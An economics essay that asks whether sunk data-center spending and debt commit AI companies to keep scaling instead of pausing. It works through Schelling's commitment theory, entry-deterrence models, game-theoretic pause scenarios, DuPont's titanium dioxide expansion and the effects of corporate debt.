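# Sunk Compute Investment and Debt as Commitments to Keep Scaling AI

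## The argument that money already spent rules out a pause

Companies train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems in data centers, which are buildings full of specialized chips that need heavy power lines and cooling equipment. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spend the most on data centers, and analysts usually count Oracle as the fifth of these "hyperscalers". OpenAI and Anthropic, which develop some of the leading models, rent much of their capacity from these companies. All of these firms have made long-term promises to pay for capacity, and the sums are now so large that some writers doubt whether anyone could stop scaling AI.

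People inside the AI industry have begun to ask for a slower pace. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed a mechanism for a coordinated global pause, and in September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development so that work on preventing harm could catch up. Skeptics answer that the money already spent on computing capacity, and the debt behind it, commits developers to keep scaling, which means training larger models on more chips. Whether they are committed depends on which costs a pause would add, who would bear them, and whether those costs bind a firm to running its existing capacity or to building more.

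The four biggest spenders put over $210 billion into capital expenditure (long-lived assets such as buildings and chips) in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald (2026) in *Follow the CAPEX*, and they expect to spend $720–740 billion over the full year. Their businesses barely generate enough cash to cover it. The Turkish article *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* reports $496.7 billion of investment in the first nine months and $498 billion of cash from operations; a year earlier, cash from operations exceeded investment by $144.3 billion. The companies have therefore turned to borrowing. Mondaq's *The Financing Problem Behind the AI Infrastructure Boom* reports that the five largest hyperscalers sold about $121 billion of US corporate bonds in 2025, compared with a yearly average of $28 billion from 2020 to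 2024. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* puts the five firms' sales of investment-grade bonds at $218 billion for the first nine months of 2026. Lenders have since grown warier. Worldwide AI debt issuance fell from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September, according to Parekh (2026) in the newsletter post *AI*.

### The burned bridge

The comparison goes back to the American economist Thomas Schelling. His *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), which became chapter 2 of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), considers two people haggling over a house. Several prices would leave both of them better off than no sale, and each knows that the other would rather give ground than lose the deal, so it is puzzling that either ever holds firm. Schelling's answer was that a party can gain by giving up its own freedom to retreat: "to burn bridges behind one may suffice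 to undo an opponent." An army that burns the bridge it has just crossed cannot run, and an enemy that sees this may decide to withdraw. Schelling later recalled, in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, that he had thought of this as "the idea of commitment". Economists now use the term "commitment device" for a step a party takes that penalizes a later choice or makes it impossible, so that others believe the party will not make that choice.

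Schelling's example of a house sale shows the mechanism more precisely than the army example does. The buyer would pay up to $20,000, and the seller knows it. The buyer then makes an enforceable bet with a third person, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, and any price above $16,000 would cost him more than the house is worth to him. He is therefore not bluffing when he refuses to pay more than $16,000, and the seller must accept that price or lose the sale.

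This works only because the bet has changed the buyer's real incentive, in Schelling's words, "voluntarily, conspicuously, and irreversibly". The bet restricts the buyer without influencing the seller if the seller never hears of it, and the seller has no reason to take it seriously if the buyer can call it off. The forfeit must also be large enough, since a buyer who stood to lose only $50 would still be willing to pay $17,000.

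Making a commitment irreversible is harder than it looks. The seller can offer the third person a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet, and threaten otherwise to sell at $16,000, which would leave the third person with nothing. Schelling concluded that most contractual commitments only move the bargaining to somebody else, who may be harder to reach or have less reason to give way. Bets with many people would be harder to undo, and the same is true of loans. A single bank that has lent against a data center can waive a condition if it wants to, while a large group of bondholders will find a waiver much harder to arrange.

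### The argument applied to AI

Put as a chain of premises, the AI version runs as follows.

1. AI developers and their suppliers have sunk and borrowed vast sums to build computing capacity.
2. A developer that stopped would strand those assets (leave them unable to earn back what the owner paid) and breach the terms of its financing.
3. So it will not stop, whatever it has promised.
4. So its rivals do not expect it to stop, and they do not stop either.

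PalTech, a company that sells AI governance services, makes the plainest published case for this argument. Its post *Anthropic Proposed a Global AI Pause*, bylined marcom, contrasts Anthropic's June proposal with $7.6 trillion of AI infrastructure commitments over five years, a figure for which it cites no source. The post argues that every data center that breaks ground creates an economic constituency against slowing down, and that every chip order creates a commercial relationship that assumes continued model development. It concludes that by the time governments agreed on a pause, it would cost more than any of them would accept. This claim is as much about politics as about finance, and it overlooks an important distinction: chip buyers expect somebody to use the chips, but not necessarily to train a more capable model.

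Price of Thinking, a site on the economics of AI, offers a more deliberate version. It describes announcing a giant campus years before it opens as "commitment and pre-emption", a signal to rivals that matching the firm will be expensive. This is closer to Schelling, because the aim is to make the other side give way, but it fits badly with premise 4, in which nobody does. Schelling did allow for that outcome. He imagined two parties bargaining by letter who each sign a binding offer before learning that the other has done the same, which leaves them with irreconcilable positions and no sale. Firms that order capacity years ahead without knowing what their rivals have ordered are in a similar position.

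### Which costs a pause would add

Premises 1 and 2 conflate money that cannot be recovered, money that a firm would lose only if it stopped, and the influence of past spending on people's judgment.

A sunk cost is money already spent that a firm cannot recover whatever it does next. A rational firm ignores it when deciding whether to continue. Let *R* be the revenue the firm expects from continuing, *A* its avoidable costs (those it escapes by stopping, such as electricity or an order it has not yet signed), *S* its sunk costs, and *X* any charge it incurs only if it stops. Continuing yields *R* − *A* − *S*, and stopping yields −*S* − *X*. The firm therefore does better by continuing whenever *R* + *X* is greater than *A*, regardless of the size of *S*.

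*Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) estimates that a 200-megawatt training campus costs roughly $8.2 billion, about two-thirds of it for computing hardware. Suppose, with invented figures, that such a campus costs $0.5 billion a year to run. If it brings in $2 billion a year, the owner should keep it running, and this would be true even if it had cost twice as much to build. If revenue falls to $0.3 billion, the owner should shut it down despite the $8.2 billion already spent, unless closing would trigger a charge of more than $0.2 billion. Past spending still matters through what it bought, because an owner who already has the chips needs to cover only the cost of running them. That is a reason to keep using those chips, but not to order more.

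The burned-bridge argument therefore depends entirely on *X*, and *X* depends on contracts. A take-or-pay contract obliges a customer to pay for capacity whether or not the customer uses it, so the payment drops out of the comparison just as *S* does. It reduces the savings from stopping without adding to the cost of stopping. A covenant is a condition in a loan agreement whose breach gives the lender rights, such as demanding early repayment. It can create a real *X* if a pause cuts revenue below a level that the borrower has promised to maintain.

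Other terms determine who pays if a project stops. A special-purpose vehicle is a separate company that owns one project and owes the debt that pays for it. Recourse is the lender's right to collect from the parent company, beyond the assets pledged for the loan. Without recourse, the parent can in principle walk away and leave the lenders with the building. The lenders could lose a lot, since Van Nieuwerburgh reports that debt often covers 70 to 80% of the cost of the buildings and power equipment, while the hyperscalers' own money pays for most of the chips. Sometimes a supplier also agrees to bear some of the cost of stopping. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI trends, describes how Google and Broadcom, which gain when more of Google's chips go into service, agreed to absorb part of the losses if Anthropic or the data-center operator Fluidstack stops paying.

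Headline totals mix all of these. IT之家's *AI 基建掀起军备竞赛*, a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg count from late October, puts the future commitments of Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle at over $3 trillion, of which $1.3 trillion is for leases and $1.9 trillion for other purchases. The count includes some content licensing and consumer hardware, and leaves out existing leases and debts. When a similar total of $1.65 trillion circulated in July as "hidden debt", Leung (2026), in *No, Big Tech Isn’t Hiding $1.65 Trillion of Debt*, went through the same five companies' filings and found about $430 billion of actual borrowing, none of which was in the $1.65 trillion. That total consisted of $821 billion of leases that had not yet begun and $829 billion of orders for goods and construction. Leung writes for a firm that sells financial-data software, but anyone can check his figures against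 the filings. Money committed to such orders is neither sunk nor borrowed, and a firm that cancelled one could owe anything from nothing to the full price, depending on the contract.

In psychology, the sunk-cost fallacy is the tendency to continue something because of what one has already put into it. In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), Barry Staw had business students play executives allocating research money. Students who had chosen a failing investment themselves later gave it more than those who had inherited someone else's choice. In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (1985), Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer sold theater season tickets at a discount to randomly chosen buyers and at full price to the rest. The full-price buyers went to more plays in the first half of the season, though the tickets were otherwise identical.

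David Cahn, an investor at Sequoia Capital, saw something similar among cloud companies in July 2024, in a passage that the programmer Willison quotes on his blog: "With more commitment comes more confidence, and this loop becomes self-reinforcing." This is an investor's impression, and evidence from students and theatergoers is a weak basis for predicting what a corporate board will do. Boards also hear from shareholders, who in late October 2026 cut the market value of four of the biggest spenders by $900 billion in one day after their quarterly results, according to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026). Still, this pull could matter in a way the algebra leaves out, because it would encourage a firm to build more as well as to run what it has.

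### What each kind of pause would idle

"Stopping" in premise 2 is vague, and whether the premise holds depends on what stops. In a training pause, a developer stops training its most capable models but continues to serve customers. The assets at risk are its training clusters, which it can use to serve customers if there is enough demand. Location limits this somewhat. Training can run far from users, so firms put training sites where power is cheap, but Van Nieuwerburgh notes that serving often needs quick responses and sites near large populations.

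The best case against premise 2 appeared in the bond-market publication GlobalCapital. Responding to Amodei's call, *Dreams of an AI slowdown won't keep the bond market safe* argues that slower development would be unlikely to reduce capital spending, because customers would keep adopting existing models and would need computing power to run them. If so, a training pause would leave little computing capacity unused, and lenders would have little to fear from it. An Epoch AI estimate supports this. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used perhaps 10 to 15% of the world's AI computing capacity for research, training and serving combined, and all the leading developers together probably used less than half, only part of which went to training the most capable models.

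But the leading developers' share is growing, and Epoch AI expects it may become much larger within a few years. GlobalCapital gives no usage figures either, and in the same editorial it doubts that customers who now use AI for free will pay real money for it. Fitzgerald expects the four big spenders to reach about a trillion dollars in 2027 "barring some serious 'pacing' of the AI market", so at least one close observer of these budgets thinks a slowdown could cut them.

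In a release pause, a developer withholds new models but keeps selling existing ones, and no chips need to sit idle. It loses the revenue the new model would have brought in, plus any customers who switch to a rival with a better model. If it has borrowed on the expectation of rapid growth, these losses could be worse than a few idle clusters.

A building pause halts construction or orders for new capacity. Existing capacity keeps running, but the pause strands half-finished sites and equipment on order. In this kind of pause, the $3 trillion of commitments would lead to losses, and much of the loss would fall on builders, chipmakers and their lenders. Firms would still save any money they had planned to spend but not yet committed by contract. Heavy debt can even cause a building pause, when lenders refuse to finance the next site.

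### Rivalry, and commitments nobody meant to make

A developer might also refuse to pause because of competition, regardless of what it has already spent. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a situation in which each developer does better by racing, whatever the others do, even if all of them would prefer that everyone slowed down. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave this sort of reason in February 2026, when the company dropped its pledge to pause. According to the newsletter Memorandum, he told *TIME* that a lone pause would not have made the world safer while less careful labs went on. Cahn similarly argues in Sequoia Capital's *The Game Theory of AI CapEx* that a company with the only AI business in the world would take its time with construction, wait for revenue and adjust its designs as it went.

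A developer that keeps going because of rivalry would be free to stop if all its rivals kept to a joint pause, but one that keeps going because of its financing would still face the same creditors and covenants, and so would have reason to resist the pause. A short stop is weaker evidence, but still some evidence. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that a security breach in July 2026 had forced the company to pause its model training, so whatever OpenAI had spent did not rule out a brief pause.

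A firm can make this kind of commitment without intending to. It may sign a 15-year lease because the landlord's bank insists on one, and find later that the lease has made a promise to pause harder to believe. AlgorithmWatch's *Maybe there is no AI bubble* calls this path dependence, meaning that past decisions narrow later choices whether or not anyone planned it. Schelling thought that an observer can seldom tell a calculated commitment from an intuitive or inadvertent one. An accidental commitment can bind a firm as tightly as a deliberate one, but the firm has had no reason to make it visible to rivals. Rivals can read in Alphabet's latest results that the company has $924 billion of future purchase commitments, but it is much harder to find out what Alphabet would owe if it cancelled them, and the argument depends on that amount.

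## What built capacity commits a firm to

In the 1970s, economists studying monopoly asked whether spending on capacity could commit a firm to later actions. One idea was that an established firm (the "incumbent") might keep a newcomer (the "entrant") out of its market by building more capacity than it needed. An incumbent with a large plant can flood the market if an entrant arrives, and an entrant that expects this will stay away. Spence (1977), in *Entry, Capacity, Investment and Oligopolistic Pricing*, argued that the plant need not run at full capacity while nobody enters. On this view, capacity deters entrants partly because the firm cannot undo the investment, which makes even the idle part of the plant a commitment in Schelling's sense.

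### Why a threat to use capacity can be empty

In an example with invented figures, two firms sell the same product, such as computing time, at a price of 120 minus their total output. Each unit costs 20 to produce and requires a unit of capacity, which costs 20 to build. A firm that hasn't built yet therefore counts a cost of 40 per unit, while a firm that already has the capacity counts only 20, because the building cost is sunk.

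In Spence's reasoning, the incumbent might build 60 units of capacity and announce that it will use all of them if anyone enters. An entrant that believes this would do best to make 10 units. The price would be 50, and the entrant would earn 10 on each unit, or 100 in all. If it costs 150 to set up, the entrant stays out. The incumbent then makes 50 units, leaves 10 units of capacity idle and earns 1,300 after paying for its capacity.

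In *The Role of Investment in Entry-Deterrence* (1979; published in the *Economic Journal* in 1980), Avinash Dixit asked what the incumbent would do if the entrant came anyway. Suppose the entrant makes 20 units. If the incumbent made 60 units, its full capacity, the price would fall to 40 and it would earn 1,200 above its running costs. If it made only 40, the price would be 60 and it would earn 1,600. The incumbent would therefore not carry out its threat to run at full capacity. An entrant that foresees this expects to earn 400, more than the 150 it costs to set up, so it enters. The incumbent has spent 400 on 20 units of capacity that it never uses. In the terms used in the Athens University of Economics and Business lecture notes *Entry Deterrence and Predation*, Spence's equilibrium was not "subgame-perfect". A subgame-perfect equilibrium contains only threats that a party would carry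 out when the time came.

Built capacity still has some effect on output in Dixit's version. A firm with a cost of *c* per unit earns the most by making (120 − *c* − *r*) / 2 units when its rival makes *r* units. If neither firm has built anything, both face a cost of 40 and each makes 26.7 units. If the first firm has already built capacity for 40 units, it counts a cost of only 20 on each of them, so it makes 40, and the second firm's best response is to make 20.

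| Capacity the first firm has already built | First firm makes | Second firm makes | Price | First firm's profit | Second firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7 | 26.7 | 66.7 | 711 | 711 |
| 40 | 40 | 20 | 60 | 800 | 400 |
| 60 | 40 | 20 | 60 | 400 | 400 |

The profits are net of building costs but not of the entrant's set-up cost. Building in advance raises the first firm's profit from 711 to 800, but only because the firm stops at 40. Any capacity beyond that would stand idle. Building only 20 in advance would make no difference, because the firm would go on to build 26.7 anyway.

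The University of Ferrara slides *The Role of Investment in Entry-Deterrence* show when the incumbent in Dixit's model can keep a rival out. In their example, a rival never enters if its set-up cost is above 711, and enters whatever the incumbent has built if it is below 400. The incumbent's capacity affects whether the rival enters only between those two values. At a set-up cost of 500, about 36 units of capacity are enough to keep the rival out, and a monopolist would have built 40 anyway. The incumbent uses all the capacity it builds whether or not the rival enters.

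### Running what exists and building more

The same arithmetic applies to a company that owns data centers, if it has the costs in the example and is too small to affect the price of computing. At a price above 40, it runs everything it has and builds more. At a price below 20, it shuts down. Between 20 and 40, it pauses building but keeps running what it has. In that range, its sunk capacity commits it to keep operating but doesn't commit it to expanding.

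A large firm also has to consider how its output affects the price. When the first firm in the example makes 40 units and its rival makes 20, one more unit would sell for nearly 60. But it would also lower the price of the firm's other 40 units by 1 each, so it would add only about 20 to revenue. That covers the unit's running cost but leaves nothing towards the cost of building capacity. The larger a firm's existing business, the sooner it stops wanting to expand, unless demand grows.

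Half-finished sites fall between finished and unbuilt ones. If the firm has already paid 15 of the 20 it costs to build a unit, finishing it costs 5 and running it costs 20, so the firm will finish it if it expects to earn more than 25. Each stage of construction lowers the revenue needed to justify finishing. A company with many sites under construction could therefore keep adding capacity for some time after it stops starting new sites, even if it never promised to.

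Capacity also wears out. When a chip needs replacing, its owner again faces the full cost of 40, not 20, and can decide again whether to buy. Computing hardware makes up most of the cost of a training campus and ages faster than the building around it. Owning chips therefore commits a firm for less time than owning a building does, which matters for any pause expected to last several years.

A large investment does not always keep a firm in business, either. In Dixit's model, an incumbent that has built capacity never leaves the market. Wickelgren (2000), in the US Federal Trade Commission working paper *The Effect of Exit on Entry Deterrence Strategies*, considered firms with large overheads that they could avoid by closing. In the example, if the incumbent with 40 units must also pay 1,700 a year in such overheads, it stays open when it has no rival, because it earns 2,400 above its running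 costs. Once a rival enters, it earns only 1,600, so it closes, even though it has sunk 800 in its plant. Wickelgren's real-world example is American Airlines, which abandoned its San Jose hub shortly after Southwest Airlines entered that market.

Bagwell and Ramey, in *Capacity, Entry, and Forward Induction*, extended Dixit's model to include overheads that a firm can avoid by leaving the market, and found that they typically lead the incumbent to build less. An entrant can arrive with a large plant and push the incumbent out, and the incumbent has to leave it room to prevent this. An AI developer with a large payroll and short-term cloud rentals could leave the market more easily than one that has paid for its chips, because less of its cost of staying in business is already sunk.

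Dixit assumed that firms choose how much to produce and let the market set the price. *Capacity Precommitment as a Barrier to Entry* (Deneckere, Faith and two co-authors, 2000) instead has two firms build capacity in turn and then compete on price. Firms in this model cannot add capacity quickly once price competition starts, so an incumbent that keeps a rival out may hold idle capacity, as in Spence's model. Whether this describes AI depends on whether the companies compete mainly on price and on how long a new data center takes to build.

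### Two developers deciding whether to pause

Dixit asked whether a firm would carry out a threat once the moment came, and the same question applies to a promise to pause. Suppose two developers must each decide whether to pause or keep scaling, with payoffs that are again invented. If both pause, each gets 8. If both scale, each gets 5, because they are racing into dangers that both would prefer to avoid. If only one scales, it gets 7 and the one that paused gets 2.

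A developer that expects the other to pause does better by pausing too, since 8 is better than 7, and one that expects the other to scale does better by scaling too, since 5 is better than 2. Both pausing and both scaling are therefore equilibria, meaning that neither developer can gain by changing its choice on its own. Which one they reach depends on how much they trust each other. With these payoffs, a developer should pause only if it thinks there is more than a 75% chance that the other will. In the prisoner's dilemma that Axios described, by contrast, a developer does better by scaling even if it is certain that the other will pause.

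Suppose each developer has a sunk cost of 4. This lowers every payoff by 4, so it doesn't change the choice between pausing and scaling. A charge of 3 that a developer pays only if it pauses can change that choice, because it lowers only the payoffs from pausing.

| | Pause, if the rival pauses | Scale, if the rival pauses | Pause, if the rival scales | Scale, if the rival scales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
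| No extra cost | 8 | 7 | 2 | 5 |
| Sunk cost of 4 in every case | 4 | 3 | −2 | 1 |
| Charge of 3 for pausing | 5 | 7 | −1 | 5 |

With the charge, each developer does better by scaling, whatever the other does, and both end up with 5. In this game, any charge over 1 rules out a joint pause, because without the charge, pausing together was only 1 better than scaling alone. A smaller charge makes the pause more fragile. With a charge of 0.5, a developer would have to be 87.5% sure that its rival would pause before pausing itself, up from 75%.

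The size of the charge also determines what an agreement could achieve. With a charge of 2, a joint pause would be worth 6 to each developer, more than the 5 each would get without one, but each would be tempted to break it. This version is a prisoner's dilemma, and an enforceable treaty would help them. With a charge of 3, a joint pause would be worth only 5 to each, so a treaty would gain them nothing unless somebody reduced the charge.

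The lender, landlord or supplier owed the charge for pausing could agree to reduce it, since it collects none of it if the developer keeps scaling. In the game, that party would be better off accepting 0.9 from a developer that paused than holding out for 3 and never receiving it. Schelling's house buyer faced the same difficulty in making his bet binding. A real creditor would also consider whether the pause put the rest of its money at risk, which the game leaves out.

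A charge on only one developer can be enough to prevent a joint pause. Suppose A must pay 3 if it pauses and its rival, B, faces no such charge. A will scale whatever B does. B would join a pause, but it knows that A will not, so it scales too. Because of A's contract, B gets 5 instead of the 8 it would have had from a joint pause. Outsiders can rarely know about such a charge, and if B does not, it may pause anyway and get 2.

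A commitment can also favor a pause. Suppose A signs an enforceable bond that costs it 4 if it scales. Scaling is then worth 3 to A if B pauses and 1 if B scales, so A does better by pausing in both cases. B can see this and pauses too, since pausing gives it 8 and scaling gives it 7. Both get 8, and A never pays the bond. One developer with a credible penalty for scaling could therefore secure the pause for both, but in practice it would need someone able to verify that it had scaled and willing to collect.

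Dixit's model qualifies the row for sunk costs, because a developer's earlier purchases can change the cost of scaling. Suppose scaling requires chips that cost 4, and the payoffs of 7 and 5 from scaling already include that cost. A developer that buys the chips before deciding has spent the 4 even if it then pauses. If the chips would sit idle, pausing is worth 4 when the rival pauses and −2 when it scales, so scaling is better either way. Buying early therefore has the same effect as a charge of 4 on pausing.

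But if the developer could use the chips to serve customers during the pause and earn back 3.5 of the 4, a joint pause would be worth 7.5, which still beats 7. In this game, the developer must earn back more than 3 for the pause to be worth more than 7. The burned-bridge argument therefore holds for chips that can only be used to train the next model, and it weakens as demand for running existing models grows. It also covers only the chips the developer has already bought, not those a larger model would need.

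### Whether rivals back off or follow

Building in advance helped the first firm in the output example because its rival responded by making less. In the pause game, however, when a developer commits to scaling, its rival scales too and both are worse off. *The Fat-Cat Effect, the Puppy-Dog Ploy, and the Lean and Hungry Look* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1984) classifies such cases by whether an investment makes a firm a tougher or softer competitor, and whether its rivals respond to toughness by retreating or by becoming tougher.

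If an investment makes a firm tougher and its rivals would retreat, the firm should invest more than it otherwise would, which Fudenberg and Tirole called the "top dog" strategy. If rivals would fight back, the firm does better as a "puppy dog" that stays small and unthreatening. Some investments make a firm softer, such as advertising that wins loyal customers, because the firm would then lose money on those customers by cutting prices. A "fat cat" makes that kind of investment because its rivals will also compete less aggressively, while a firm with a "lean and hungry look" avoids it because its rivals would take advantage. Eric Rasmusen's teaching page *The Fudenberg-Tirole Taxonomy* gives the example of a company considering competing with Sony in audio products. If Sony would respond by staying out, the company should enter on a large scale. If the company hopes for gentle treatment,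 it should enter with a small capacity so that Sony does not feel threatened.

An incumbent that can drive its rival out of the market should be tough in either case, because a rival that has left cannot fight back. This might describe a large AI developer facing a small one that can barely afford to train competitive models, but it does not describe the largest developers facing each other well.

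This is a problem for the view that AI companies are deliberately making it hard for themselves to stop scaling. If rivals will not stop, as the argument's fourth premise holds, a company gains little by showing them that it cannot stop either. A company that would prefer a joint pause is worse off if it makes such a commitment, and its best policy is to keep its contracts short so that it can still stop. Deliberately committing to scale makes sense only for a company that expects its rivals to back down or would rather race than pause together.

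The same data center can discourage some competitors from building and encourage others. In the market for rented computing, extra capacity lowers the price, which gives other cloud companies a reason to build less. In the race to train the best model, it may give other developers a reason to build more. The first effect mainly applies to cloud companies that rent out most of their capacity, and the second to developers that use most of theirs for training. So I would expect Oracle and Anthropic to draw different conclusions from a rival's announcement of a giant data center campus.

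### The value of waiting

A firm that makes an irreversible investment gives up the chance to learn more before deciding. Suppose a data center costs 100 to build and is equally likely to be worth 160 or 60, and the owner will learn which in a year. Building now gives an expected gain of 10. Waiting a year and building only if the value is 160 gives an expected gain of 30, less whatever the owner loses through the delay. If the possible values were 190 and 30, building now would still gain 10, but waiting would gain 45 before that loss. Greater uncertainty therefore makes waiting more valuable, even when the average outcome is the same.

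The threat of a rival entering first can push a firm to invest sooner. Ruble (2019), in *Preemption with an endogenously sunk cost*, modeled two firms that want to enter a market with room for both, while the equipment they need gets steadily cheaper. Only one of them can buy its equipment in small steps that the other can see. That firm starts buying when its rival would otherwise want to enter, adds just enough to keep the rival waiting, and then buys the rest in one purchase. Ruble's example of a firm that could build in small steps is Google, which in the late 1990s linked together ordinary personal computers instead of buying one large system.

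When Ruble let the price of equipment vary unpredictably in his model, greater volatility led the firm to delay its final purchase, even though it faced a rival. The rival could not build in stages, so two developers competing on equal terms might wait less. Still, the result suggests that a company unsure of future demand has reason to spend a little at a time. Each payment for land or a power connection then lets it build the next stage without obliging it to.

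Ruble ends with the Spanish conqueror Hernando Cortés, who scuttled his ships in Mexico so that his men could not retreat. The story is often used to illustrate commitment, but Cortés waited nearly six months after landing to do it. In that time he dealt with local peoples, began to build a colony and sent his best ship to Spain to win the king's support. He destroyed the rest after some of his men plotted to sail back to Cuba. By then he knew far more about his prospects than when he landed.

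### DuPont's bet on titanium dioxide

The best-documented attempt to get ahead of rivals by building capacity was made by the American chemical company DuPont in the market for titanium dioxide, a white pigment used in paint, paper and plastics. *Capacity Expansion in the Titanium Dioxide Industry* (Ghemawat, 1984) studies the industry. In April 1978, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, charged DuPont with trying to monopolize the market. The FTC's opinion, published in *Federal Trade Commission Decisions* (1980), draws on DuPont's internal planning papers, which show what its managers expected their rivals to do.

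By 1972 DuPont had a large cost advantage. It alone could make the pigment by a continuous process from cheap, low-grade ore. The better ore that some rivals needed had become much more expensive, and new pollution rules had raised costs for those that used an older process. An internal task force told DuPont's executives that the company could capture all the growth in demand, raising its market share from 30% to 56% by 1980 and perhaps 65% by 1985. DuPont expanded two plants and planned a third at De Lisle, Mississippi.

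De Lisle's first production line would make 150,000 tons a year, nearly a fifth of the industry's total capacity of 770,000 tons, according to the University of Ferrara's slides, *Preemptive Capacity Expansion in the Titanium Dioxide Industry*. The slides give a price elasticity of demand of −0.3, so a 10% price cut would raise sales by only about 3%. A plant of that size could sell its output at a good price only if the market grew or other plants closed, and a second new plant of the same size would have kept both from doing so.

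When the 1975 recession came, the task force offered DuPont's executives a choice between finishing De Lisle and aiming for 60% of the market, or holding its share at 43% and building no new plant until 1985. It predicted that any delay would encourage competitors to expand. It also warned that customers had been counting on the plant since DuPont announced it, and would lose confidence in the company if it backed out. The executives went ahead with De Lisle. The announcement had thus given DuPont a reason to finish the plant that did not appear in any contract. A cloud company might similarly lose customers by cancelling a campus that they had planned around.

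Demand did not recover as DuPont had hoped. Total consumption in 1977 was no higher than in 1972, and the older plants that DuPont expected to close stayed open. DuPont's share reached 43% in 1978, below the 51.8% it had planned. The company indefinitely postponed De Lisle's second line, which was to have made 220,000 tons. By late 1977 it had spent $142 million on the project and was considering whether to delay the first line. The pigments department wanted to finish that line even if the plant then stood idle for a year, and DuPont continued the work.

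This closely matches Dixit's distinction. DuPont finished the line it had already spent heavily on and dropped the one it had barely begun. The FTC accepted "the costs already sunk" as a legitimate business reason for finishing. Strictly speaking, the reason was that the remaining cost was small compared with what a working plant could earn, and that customers were expecting the plant.

In October 1980, the FTC dismissed the case. It found that DuPont had planned its capacity to fit reasonable forecasts of demand, had built plants of an efficient size and had not sold below cost. It also considered Spence's theory by name and found that it did not fit, because DuPont had not built spare capacity to hold in reserve against its rivals. The FTC was deciding whether DuPont had broken the law, so its ruling leaves open whether the expansion kept rivals out. The judge who first heard the case noted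 that no competitor had begun an expansion program since 1970, but with consumption flat, competitors had little reason to expand whatever DuPont did.

### Evidence from other chemical industries

*Excess Capacity as a Barrier to Entry* (Lieberman, 1987) provides broader evidence than one company's story, using case examples and statistical models of when firms invested in 38 chemical product industries. Lieberman found that incumbents rarely built excess capacity in advance to keep entrants out, and that incumbents and entrants generally invested in similar ways. This is consistent with Dixit's prediction that idle capacity makes a poor threat, but it is equally consistent with firms never having thought of the strategy or having found it too expensive.

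*Postentry Investment and Market Structure in the Chemical Processing Industries* (Lieberman, 1987), a companion study of 39 chemical industries, found that incumbents in industries with few large sellers did invest faster after a newcomer arrived, which in Fudenberg and Tirole's terms means they chose to fight. When another incumbent expanded, they retreated, cutting back to make room for it. Neither pattern appeared in industries with many sellers.

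The largest AI spenders are also few, but the surge in their combined spending suggests that they have not made room for one another in this way. Rapidly growing demand could explain this without any strategic motive, since firms do not need to make room in a market that is expanding fast enough for everyone. A slowdown in demand would be more revealing, because each company would then have to decide whether to finish its half-built sites and whether to start new ones while its rivals were cutting back.

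## What borrowing adds and what it prevents

The models in the last section left out how a firm pays for its capacity. Debt can change what a company's owners want to do, even when its loans contain no charge for pausing. The owners of a heavily indebted company may prefer a risky expansion to a safe pause, because lenders would bear much of the loss if it failed. But they may also refuse to put new money into a worthwhile project, because the lenders would take much of the gain. Debt could therefore keep a developer scaling or stop it from building.

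### Gambling with the lenders' money

Both effects come from limited liability, the rule that a company's owners can lose what they have invested but do not have to repay its debts themselves. Suppose a developer is certain to be worth 60 if it pauses. If it scales, it has a 30% chance of being worth 150 and will otherwise be worth 10, an average of 52, so its owners would choose to pause if it had no debt.

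Now suppose the developer owes 50. If it pauses, the owners keep 10 and the lenders receive 50. If it scales, the owners keep 100 with a probability of 0.3 and nothing otherwise, or 30 on average, so they scale. The lenders then receive 50 if the gamble succeeds and 10 if it fails, or 22 on average.

| Debt | Owners get from pausing | Owners get from scaling, on average | Lenders get from pausing | Lenders get from scaling, on average | Owners' choice |
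|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 52 | 0 | 0 | Pause |
| 20 | 40 | 39 | 20 | 13 | Pause |
| 30 | 30 | 36 | 30 | 16 | Scale |
| 50 | 10 | 30 | 50 | 22 | Scale |

The owners' choice changes only when the debt passes about 21, so a modest loan doesn't affect it. Lenders who foresaw the problem would lend only 22 in return for a promise to repay 50. A company can still end up in this position if its prospects worsen after it borrows.

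A firm might also borrow strategically. Brander and Lewis (1986), in *Oligopoly and Financial Structure*, modeled two firms that choose how much to borrow, then how much to produce, before knowing how strong demand will be. Owners get nothing if the firm goes bankrupt, so they ignore bad outcomes and choose output that suits the good ones. Brander and Lewis compared these owners to a football team that takes chances it would normally avoid because it is losing late in a game.

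A firm's debt can also make its rival produce less. Suppose the price in the last section's output example is instead either 140 or 100 minus total output, with equal probability, and each unit costs 40. Without debt, each firm makes 26.7 units and earns 711 on average, as before. If the first firm owes 400, a weak market would leave nothing for its owners after the debt, so they plan only for a strong one. The firm makes 40 units, and its rival cuts back to 20. The first firm's average profit rises to 800, shared between its owners and lenders, and its rival's falls to 400. These figures match those from Dixit's model when the first firm had already built capacity for 40 units.

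If both firms borrow, each produces 33.3 units and average profits fall to 444, counting creditors' losses. As with built capacity, borrowing helps a firm only if its rival responds by cutting back.

Brander and Lewis assumed that each firm's plant was fixed, so their result concerns how much a firm produces with the plant it has. They also assumed that extra output is most profitable when times are good. If an aggressive move is most profitable in bad times, as advertising might be in a slack market, debt makes firms less aggressive. Owners with heavy debts therefore favor whichever choice is riskier. For an AI developer, the riskier choice is probably scaling, because the cost of training a larger model is fairly certain and the demand for it is not. But pausing alone, in the hope that rivals or governments would follow, would also be a gamble.

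Lenders may be able to prevent the gamble. Brander and Lewis left out covenants, and in the first example a lender that could veto scaling would do so, because it expects 50 from a pause and 22 from scaling. In the burned-bridge argument, covenants penalize pausing, but some covenants could penalize scaling instead.

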